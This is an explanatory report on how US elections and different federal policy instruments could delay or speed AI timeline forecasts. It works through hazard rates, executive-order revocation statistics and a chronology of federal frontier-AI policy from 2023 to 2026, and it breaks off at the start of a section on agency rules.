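# US Elections and the Risk of AI Policy Reversal in AI Timeline Forecasts

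## How an election could change an AI timeline forecast

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. Forecasters usually build one from technical trends, such as how much computing power developers use and how much AI already speeds up the engineers who build it. Politics matters because the US federal government has authority over several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and could use it to slow them. An election can bring in officials who want to do that, or officials who want to lift restrictions left by their predecessors. How much either possibility should change a forecast depends partly on law and partly on arithmetic.

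### Reading a timeline forecast

A forecast needs a milestone that observers could recognise. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. A company would reach this milestone internally, and the public might not see the model until months later.

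Suppose a forecaster writing in January 2027 gives some milestone a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 90% chance of arriving by January 2037. (These numbers are invented, like all the probabilities and rates below.) January 2030 is the median, meaning the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by then as not. January 2037 is the 90th percentile, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The first 50 percentage points span three years, and the next 40 span seven. A lopsided forecast like this makes sense because a technology can arrive decades later than expected but cannot arrive before today.

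A policy change can move the median and the 90th percentile by different amounts. If a federal rule halted all progress toward the milestone throughout 2031, but had no effect before or after, the median would stay at January 2030 because half of the probability lies before the halt. The 90th percentile would slip by a year, to January 2038, and someone who looked only at the median would miss this delay.

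Forecasters also differ in what they assume about government, and they do not always state the assumption clearly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters acknowledge that they had been unclear. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming none. They now forecast on the condition that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes a government slowdown. To get an actual calendar date from such a forecast, a reader has to add the whole effect of policy. If a forecaster has already pushed the dates back to allow for regulation, adding that effect again would count it twice.

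### Four federal instruments

The federal government can act on frontier AI through a voluntary accord, an executive order, an agency rule or a statute. These are listed from easiest to hardest to undo.

The White House and AI companies can agree to a voluntary accord quickly, and any signatory can walk away from it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed one with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to run internal controls, bring in an independent outside auditor and have a committee of each company's board review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). The signatories left open the possibility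 of turning its steps into law later.

An executive order is a written directive from the president that needs no vote in Congress. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, says that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. The president who signed an order can revoke it, and later presidents generally can too. Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power, and courts sometimes review whether an order is lawful. The order now in force on frontier AI, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, sets up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

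An agency rule is a regulation that a body such as the Commerce Department writes under a power given by statute. For most rules, the Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to publish a draft and consider public comments. Repealing a rule generally requires the same steps, so a new administration cannot cancel a finished rule on its first day the way it can cancel an executive order. Congress can overturn a rule by passing a law, and a court can strike one down, for example if the agency skipped a required step.

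A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber can enact it anyway. A statute stays in force until another statute repeals it, a court rules it unconstitutional, or it reaches an expiry date that Congress wrote into it.

The type of legal instrument does not determine how severe a measure is. Congress could pass a statute that requires only an annual report, and a president could attempt something drastic by executive order, though a court might then question the president's authority. The instruments also work together, as when Congress creates a power by statute and an agency exercises it by rule after the president orders it to begin.

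### Disclosure, release and training rules

A disclosure rule requires developers to publish, report or submit to audits, and doesn't let the government stop a model. For example, President Biden's October 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest training runs, but that reporting duty did not let officials halt a run.

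A release rule requires a model to pass a review or approval before its developer deploys it. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill with such a rule. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that they wanted the government to have the power to block the release of certain models. The bill would also have put a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could contest a block in federal court, and the draft would override, or preempt, state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A single statute could therefore tighten federal policy while overriding state policy. The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

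A training rule limits training runs, computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, so the bill also contains a release rule. It would permanently ban "superintelligence", which Sanders and Casar define in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition is close to the milestone in many timeline forecasts, so a ban that held would do much more than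 delay it.

Binding release rules and training rules both count as stringent frontier rules, since the government could use them to stop, delay or cap what a developer does, but their effects on a forecast differ by milestone. A release rule that did not cover internal use would let a developer train a system and use it in-house. Such a rule might barely change the date of the Automated Coder while postponing a milestone defined by what customers can buy. A training rule affects the dates of both milestones.

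### The calendar from 2027 to 2031

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). When the new Congress convenes in January 2027, Trump will begin the last two years of his term under divided government, meaning that the president's party does not control both chambers. Bills that the old Congress leaves unpassed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. During those two years, a new federal statute will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He can still issue executive orders, and his appointees run most of the agencies.

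The next presidential election is on November 7, 2028. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so a new president should take office on January 20, 2029, whichever party wins. A new Congress will convene a couple of weeks earlier. Midterm elections follow on November 5, 2030, and the winners take their seats in January 2031.

Election dates matter because executive orders and statutes are vulnerable to different elections. A new president can revoke every existing executive order at once. A change in control of Congress does not by itself revoke the orders, but it affects which statutes can pass and how closely committees question the agencies.

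### Hazard rates and survival

Whether a rule adopted in 2027 is still there in 2031 is a question about lifetimes, and statisticians have a standard way of handling those. The hazard rate, h, is the probability per year that something still in force ends, or that an event which has not yet happened occurs. If h stays constant, the chance that a policy survives for t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

With a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, the chance that a policy is still in force after four years is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. Each year's risk applies only to policies that have lasted until then, so subtracting 20 points a year would wrongly give 20%.

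A constant hazard rate describes an executive order poorly because the person who can most easily revoke it may change on a date known in advance. A forecaster can instead split the period into stretches, multiply each stretch's hazard rate by its length, and add the results. The exponential of the negative total is the chance that the order survives. Say the hazard is 0.05 per year for the last two years of the president who signed the order, and 0.6 per year for the first year of a successor who dislikes it. The total is 0.1 plus 0.6, and exp(−0.7) gives the order about an even chance of lasting the three years, with most of the risk in the third.

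Forecasters usually estimate the hazard rate from past cases. The cases they treat as comparable are called the reference class, and the base rate is how often the event occurred among them. If 50 past orders had been in force for a combined 400 years, and presidents had revoked 20 of them, the base rate would be 20 divided by 400, or 0.05 per year.

The choice of which past orders to count can affect a forecast more than the counting itself. The executive orders that Richards mentions include some that set up advisory committees, one that led to the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and one that barred racial discrimination in the armed forces. A contested order on AI may be very different from the average of such a varied group. A forecaster could instead count only contested orders that a president inherited from the other party. These cases would be more relevant,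 but there would be so few that one extra revocation could change the rate considerably. It is sensible to calculate both rates and compare them.

### Five questions

To get from an election to a changed forecast, a forecaster has to answer five questions in order.

1. Does a rule get adopted? This depends on who holds office, and perhaps on whether an accident or some other crisis pushes them to act.
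2. By which instrument? A president acting alone can sign an order within days. A statute takes a coalition.
3. Does it last? Here the hazard rate comes in, and the answer to the second question largely determines which reference class to use.
4. How much does it slow progress? The set of federal rules on frontier AI in force during a given period is a policy regime, and its drag is the fraction by which it lowers the yearly rate of frontier progress. Drag that lasts long enough produces a delay, the number of calendar years by which the milestone moves later.
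5. Does the milestone arrive before the rule bites? If it does, the first four answers make no difference to that milestone.

The invented forecast shows how much the fifth question can matter. Its median of three years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.23 per year for the milestone's arrival, and the same rate reproduces its 90th percentile. By the survival formula, the chance that the milestone has not arrived after two years is exp(−0.46), or 63%. The other 37% of the probability falls before January 2029, so nothing the next president signs can affect it. By January 2031, when the winners of the 2030 midterms take their seats, the probability that the milestone has arrived is 60%.

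Multiplying the answers to the other questions gives the average delay. If there is a one-in-five chance that Congress or a president adopts a rule, and an even chance that the rule then stays in force long enough to cause a full year's delay, the average delay is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. But this average combines a 90% chance of no delay with a 10% chance of a one-year delay, so a forecaster who moves the entire distribution back by five weeks gets the average right but describes neither outcome.

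A reversal, meaning formally revoking a policy or replacing it with one that has the opposite effect, can speed up frontier training only if the old policy was slowing it. Where no stringent rule is in force, an election winner who favours deregulation has little to remove.

The five answers also depend on one another. Rapid progress brings the milestone closer and gives politicians more reason to intervene, so a rule may well arrive early in the same futures where it has the least time left to affect when the milestone is reached.

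## Federal policy on frontier AI from 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and December 2026, federal policy on frontier AI changed direction twice. The first change followed the 2024 presidential election. During the second, in mid-2026, the winner of that election was still in office, and the government forced a company to take two of its models offline. For a timeline forecast, the important details at each step are which instrument officials used, whether it bound any developer, and whether it affected training.

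### Biden's reporting duty and its removal

President Biden's October 2023 executive order imposed only reporting requirements on AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Companies building very large models had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Until the Commerce Department chose its own threshold, the requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

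In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The reporting requirement therefore still depended on the executive order, which his successor could revoke with a signature.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He repealed many of Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to the White House (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Three days later he signed a new order directing agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI.

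The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for cutting burdensome regulation, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The plan made policy recommendations that did not bind companies. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the ones the department found too burdensome, and the administration considered using federal funding to press states into dropping them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. California's is already in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

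The Trump administration loosened federal AI policy in 2025, but the only federal requirement related to training that it could remove was a reporting requirement.

### The order Trump pulled and the order he signed

Federal policy changed direction in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in much of the world's software. The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on May 21. Trump called off the event because he disliked what he had read. He told reporters that he did not want to risk the American lead over China, according to O'Brien.

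Trump signed an order on June 2, this time without a ceremony. O'Brien reported that it was not immediately clear how much its text differed from the version Trump had rejected. The order gave the government up to 30 days with a model, less than some in the industry had expected. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up the review in stages. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get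 the model early.

The order's 30 days run before the developer gives the model to those other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe the period as a window before public release. The public could wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts.

Every step in this process is optional for the developer. Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for developing or releasing a model. Because coverage depends on a model's hacking ability, regardless of the size of its training run, even a company that participated fully could continue to train any model it wanted.

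But the clause against licensing applies only to that section of the order. A later provision, standard in presidential orders, preserves any authority that agencies have under existing law. The Commerce Department used one such authority, under export control law, ten days later.

### Whether the government approves releases in practice

On December 4, 2026, the newsletter Transformer described a new Senate bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in a parenthesis, without giving evidence, that the bill was "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach." That is hard to reconcile with an order that disclaims any power to license. Officials' actions in June and July 2026 support the remark better than the order does.

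On June 12 the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending access to the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the method minor and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

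This binding order stopped the distribution of models already on the market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. While in force, the order met the definition of a stringent frontier rule, although it applied to a single company.

The government lifted the controls within four weeks. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the controls came off both models, and quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5." Quartz (2026) reported on July 9 that Fable 5 was back in service but Mythos 5 was still restricted to a narrow set of American organizations. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic itself set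 the remaining limits on Mythos 5, as it had when it restricted the first Mythos to selected partners. Anthropic afterwards promised to work more closely with the government on testing before release, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without issuing a directive, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government about the partners' participation, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government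 would be "approving access customer by customer," according to a report relayed by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

About 20 partners had access to the model during the preview. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI began the general release on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Quartz reported that the administration had approved the release.

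The June order has no compulsory force, but the government has held back releases by other means. It used export control law to pull Anthropic's models from the market. It only made a request of OpenAI, which delayed the wide release of OpenAI's models by about two weeks, but that request came less than two weeks after the government had shown that it could force a company to withdraw its models.

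Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of soft compliance. 高 reports her view that a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. She may well be right, but OpenAI and Anthropic both complied, so their cases don't show what would happen if a company refused.

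It is harder to say whether approval has become routine, because the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The White House had finished the framework by the start of August, and an official confirmed this on August 3 without describing the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government has classified the tests and the thresholds. The framework itself is unclassified, but officials chose not to publish it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the companies met there on August 4, asking what standards it used and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic.

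*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that publishes its model's weights would therefore not be subject even to the voluntary review.

The next major release to run late was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but for a different reason. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after deciding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in the company's safety policy (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Officials may have been consulting with the company throughout, but OpenAI reportedly made the decision.

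Transformer's description therefore fits what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but it goes too far as an account of a standing requirement. A company that released a model without seeking approval would break no licensing law, though it would risk a directive like the one Anthropic received. This kind of approval depends on who holds office and what they think of a particular model, so new officials could drop it without revoking anything.

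### The September accord and the December deadlines

By the end of September, Trump was again arguing that companies should police themselves. On September 29, six of them signed a voluntary accord that covers training, which the June order barely addresses. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies themselves are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and after deployment.

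The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start." Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. (Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence.") By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House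 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31 and receive no findings for a year.

### Two findings to test

| Date | Step | Instrument | Did it bind developers? | Did it touch training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
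| Oct 2023 | Biden's order | Executive order using a 1950 statute | Yes, to report | Reports on large runs, with no power to stop them |
| Jan 2025 | Revocation and follow-up order | Executive orders | No, they removed a duty | Ended the reports |
| Jul 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy document | No | No |
| Dec 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Executive order | No, it directed agencies | No |
| May 21, 2026 | Draft order pulled | None | No | No |
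| Jun 2, 2026 | Order on voluntary review | Executive order | No | No limit |
| Jun 12, 2026 | Directive to Anthropic | Export control | Yes, one company, for under four weeks | No limit on runs, but it barred foreign staff from two models |
| Late Jun 2026 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Informal request | Not legally | No |
| Aug 2026 | Review framework | Unpublished voluntary framework | No | No known limit |
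| Sep 29, 2026 | Six-company accord | Voluntary accord | No | Companies monitor their own training |
| Dec 3, 2026 | Deadlines for the accord | Voluntary pledges | No | Companies set their own standards |

Federal policy on frontier AI changed substantially within one administration. The president ended a reporting duty in January 2025, and his Commerce Department took two commercial models off the market in June 2026. A forecaster who assumed that federal policy changes only on inauguration days would have missed this shift.

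The directive to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI more likely reflect both models' unusual skill at hacking than a quarrel with one company. The directive alone might reflect such a quarrel more than a change of policy, because Anthropic was in a long dispute with the Pentagon at the time (Fortune, 2026). On the day of the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that officials could "weaponize" their discretion against companies like Anthropic. But the request to OpenAI came within two weeks, and OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. If the models' hacking ability prompted both actions, policy may follow what models can do at least as closely as it follows elections, and further swings could come before 2029.

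The federal government has placed no binding limit on training by American developers. Chip export controls restrict how much computing power developers in China can buy, but do not cap training runs in the United States. The June directive came closest to a limit. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so for a few weeks some of the company's staff could not lawfully use its two newest models, presumably including for research. Anthropic could still train new models with all the computing power it had.

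This finding is less certain because directives reach companies by private letter. The public learned of the June directive because Anthropic announced it, and customers would have noticed the models disappear anyway. Neither would reveal a confidential instruction about a training run, though nothing on the public record suggests that one exists.

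## How often executive orders are reversed

Presidents have left in force about three-quarters of the orders their predecessors have signed since 1937, although a few policies switch on and off with nearly every change of party. Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of returning to office, and the next president might treat Trump's June 2026 order the same way. The survival rate a forecaster should assign to an AI order depends mainly on whether it resembles a typical order or one of the policies that switch with the party in power.

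### The long record

The National Archives' *Executive Orders Disposition Tables* give the status of every order from January 1937 to January 2017, and the Federal Register has kept the record since then. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) applied survival analysis to the orders issued up to 2013. For each year that an order remained in force, her model estimated how the order's features and the political conditions at the time raised or lowered its chance of being revoked.

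Presidents revoked 25% of the orders in Thrower's sample, according to Knowt's study notes on the paper, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*. In the notes, the hazard of revocation was 20% lower for orders signed under divided government, 24% lower for orders on foreign policy and 30% lower for orders that rested on a recent statute. It was higher for orders inherited from the other party. Thrower attributes the lower hazard under divided government to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives their successors less to object to.

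Trump signed the June 2026 order while Republicans held both chambers, which puts it in the group more likely to be reversed. Any order he signs in 2027 or 2028 will fall in the less likely group. But the difference is small, since cutting a hazard rate of 0.05 per year by a fifth raises an order's chance of surviving four years only from 82% to 85%.

These predictors are also less reliable than they look. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders, and found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial ones. Its supplement lists errors in the original data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Correcting these errors barely changed Thrower's results, but adding or dropping control variables could make most of the estimated effects positive, negative or insignificant. Disagreement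 between the two presidents was the most robust predictor.

They therefore asked the simpler question of whether an order was revoked during the next presidential term. The baseline probability was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the signing president's party had controlled Congress. If roughly half of the orders passed to a president of the other party, the rates would be around 13% after a change of party and 9% without one.

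Even the overall rate depends on what counts as a revocation. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. His White House described them as "obsolete or inactive." Excluding that order lowers the share of orders that presidents have revoked from about 25% to about 19%.

In *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (Good Authority, 2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee of George Mason University count only reversals by later presidents. They report that 508 of the 4,244 orders signed from Truman to Obama, or 12%, had been reversed this way. They credit Reagan with at most 52 reversals, so their count can't include all of those in his 1986 order. New presidents reversed an average of 7.8 orders a year after a change of party and 7.1 without one. Pfiffner and Lee suspect the gap is small because most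 orders are routine and administrative, and neither party has much reason to fight over them.

### The early revocations of 2017, 2021 and 2025

Recent presidents have reversed executive orders faster. The table covers the last five changes of party. The totals for Clinton and George W. Bush are estimates from their yearly averages.

| New president | Predecessor's orders | Revoked early | Share | Period counted |
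|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | about 370 | 25 | 7% | First year |
| Obama, 2009 | about 290 | 9 | 3% | First year |
| Trump, 2017 | 277 | 11 | 4% | On taking office |
| Biden, 2021 | 220 | 31 | 14% | First three weeks |
| Trump, 2025 | 162 | 73 | 45% | First two months |

The first three counts come from *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how Congress and public opinion restrain presidents who want to change existing orders. Obama's total is from Pew Research Center's *Obama issued fewer executive orders on average than any president since Cleveland* (2017). The 2021 figures are from *Why Revoking Trump’s Executive Orders Isn’t Enough To Undo Their Effects* (2021). Biden continued to revoke orders after those first weeks, and by January 2025 about a third of Trump's first-term orders had been revoked.

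On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's actions with one signature. The list in the Federal Register (2025) contains 67 executive orders and 11 memoranda, with the AI order among them. Biden had signed 162 orders, according to Wikipedia's *List of executive actions by Joe Biden*, so 41% of them disappeared in a day. Trump revoked 18 more actions in March, six of them executive orders, in the text reproduced as the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) counts 19.)

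The 45% figure may overstate the future rate. Six of the orders on the January list only set out who would run a department or office if its head could not. Others had undone policies from Trump's first term, and the president who takes office in 2029 will have no earlier term to restore. But Trump showed how easy it is to revoke many orders at once, and the rate had already risen sharply under Biden. For an order that passes to a president of the other party, a third to a half now seems a better estimate of the chance of revocation than the long-run 13%.

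### Policies that flip with the White House

The Mexico City policy is the extreme case. When in force, it denies certain US aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion as a method of family planning. Reagan announced it in 1984, and it has been reversed all six times the White House has changed party since. Clinton rescinded it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Obama rescinded it in 2009, Trump restored it in 2017, Biden rescinded it in 2021 and Trump restored it in 2025, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, updated February 2026) by the health research organisation KFF.

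WBHM's *Trump re-enacts policy banning aid to groups abroad* describes every newly elected Republican president as reinstating the policy. George H. W. Bush is a small exception because he inherited it from Reagan in 1989 and kept it. Congress also imposed a modified version for one year at the end of Clinton's presidency, as part of a deal to pay US debts to the United Nations.

A raw rate of six out of six implies that the next change of party is certain to bring a reversal, which is too strong a conclusion from six cases. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary reversal and one imaginary survival to the record. With k reversals in n opportunities, the estimate becomes

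(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of reversal as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of reversals in n cases. For the Mexico City policy, this gives 7/8, or about 88%, after a change of party. The single handover within a party brought no reversal, which gives 1/3. The rule hardly changes the estimate in large samples. For example, Trump revoked 67 out of 162 orders, and the rule changes that rate from 41.4% to 41.5%.

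With no data, the formula gives 50%, so the 1/3 for a handover within a party comes mostly from that starting assumption and hardly from 1989. The formula also treats the six changes of party as independent events with the same odds, although each president was responding to the one before. The biggest problem is selection, since people cite the Mexico City policy precisely because it always flips when the party changes, while partisan policies that stayed in place attract less notice.

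*Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives a less famous example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. The paper lists no reversal after Trump took office in 2017. Three reversals in three changes of party give 80% on the corrected formula. If Obama's reversal counts as surviving the 2017 change, the estimate drops to 67%.

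An AI order is not as reliably partisan as an abortion rule, so a Democratic successor might well find Trump's voluntary review too weak without wanting to abolish it. A successor might also keep the review for the power that comes with early access to unreleased models. In *Why Revoking Trump’s Executive Orders Isn’t Enough To Undo Their Effects*, Thrower says that presidents generally like to hold on to anything that gives them power.

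### When revocation and practice come apart

The disposition tables record legal status. Whether officials change what they do is a separate matter, and the two can differ in either direction.

Revoking an order can have no practical effect. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return certain surplus military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment. Lowande and Poznansky found no general increase in the weapons police received afterwards. An order can also have no practical effect while it remains in force. Obama directed the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention centre in 2009, but it was still open in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

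Presidents can also bring a policy back under another name. Trump's 2017 version of the Mexico City policy, called Protecting Life in Global Health Assistance, covered far more money than the original. In January 2026 his administration turned the latest version into agency rules, which a successor may find harder to undo than a memorandum. Presidents had mostly used memoranda for this policy, so none of those reversals appears in the counts of executive orders.

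Agencies may also carry on as before after a revocation. Andrew Rudalevige, a political scientist at Bowdoin College, told the same reporters that agencies "get moving in a certain direction" under an order, and that their procedures and culture can be hard to change. Trump's 2025 order addressed this by requiring White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders.

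The June 2026 AI order created little that would be physically hard to undo. Lowande and Poznansky classify orders by whether they directly release, move or reassign government property or staff. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders that did and 30% of the others. An order that sets up a review process probably belongs in the second group. But the classified tests, and the staff who know how to run them, could outlast the order that called for them. A new president could revoke Trump's order and have the same officials testing models under a new one within a month. That would count as a revocation in the data, though the companies might notice little difference.

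### The test of the 2023 commitments

There is much less evidence on voluntary accords. The best test is the commitments Biden's White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023 and nine more over the following year. These included promises to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of these low scores may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements, but outsiders cannot tell because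 the White House set up no way of checking.

The companies' commitments formally survived the change of administration. Wang and colleagues note that Trump rescinded Biden's AI order but that the commitments "were not undone." The companies had said they would keep to them until regulations covering the same issues took effect, and no such federal regulation has followed. Because the commitments have been through one change of party without being cancelled, the corrected formula gives them a two-in-three chance of surviving the next one.

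That figure is weak evidence of how companies behaved, because an accord can remain formally in force even if everyone ignores it. The scores stop three weeks before Trump took office, so they cannot show whether companies did less once the officials who had obtained the promises were gone. Trump's White House negotiated its own accord in September 2026. Every signatory except xAI had already signed Biden's commitments, which suggests that the earlier promises no longer mattered much to officials.

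The September accord does call for more from the companies' own organisations. A company might keep its outside auditor and its board's compliance reviews after the White House loses interest, particularly if investors or state regulators come to expect them.

### A range for January 2029

A forecaster can weight the rates above by how closely an AI order resembles each kind of case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it behaves like a routine order (13% reversal rate after a change of party), a 50% chance that it behaves like the average order under recent presidents (about 40%), and a 30% chance that it behaves like the Mexico City policy (88%). The weighted average reversal rate is about 49%. The weights are a judgment, and reasonable alternatives give results from 35% to 65%.

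If the same party keeps the White House, the reversal rate would be about 9% based on the long record, or 33% based on the single Mexico City handover. Weighting these estimates at 70% and 30% gives a 16% chance of reversal, so an order would have roughly a 75% to 90% chance of surviving.

The table gives the chance that each survives to the end of 2029 if it is still in place on inauguration day. The figures for accords are based on one case, so they deserve much less confidence.

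| | Other party wins in 2028 | Same party wins in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI executive order, still formally in force | 35–65% | 75–90% |
| Voluntary accord, not formally cancelled | 65–90% | 75–95% |
| Voluntary accord, with the White House still pressing companies to comply | 15–40% | 40–70% |

Trump could also replace his own order or accord before then. He pulled one AI order on the day he was due to sign it, so a one-in-ten chance over the next two years seems about right. As of December 2026, that lowers an AI order's chances of survival to about 30–60% if the other party wins and 70–80% if it doesn't. A successor who replaced the order with compulsory review would count here as having ended it, even though federal policy would be stricter.

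## How durable agency rules are after Loper Bright and under the Congressional Review Act

An agency usually needs a year or more to repeal a final rule, but officials can stop enforcing it much sooner. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, but the rule remained law for another 18 months. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how long a rule will remain law and how long the agency will enforce it.

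### The life of a rule

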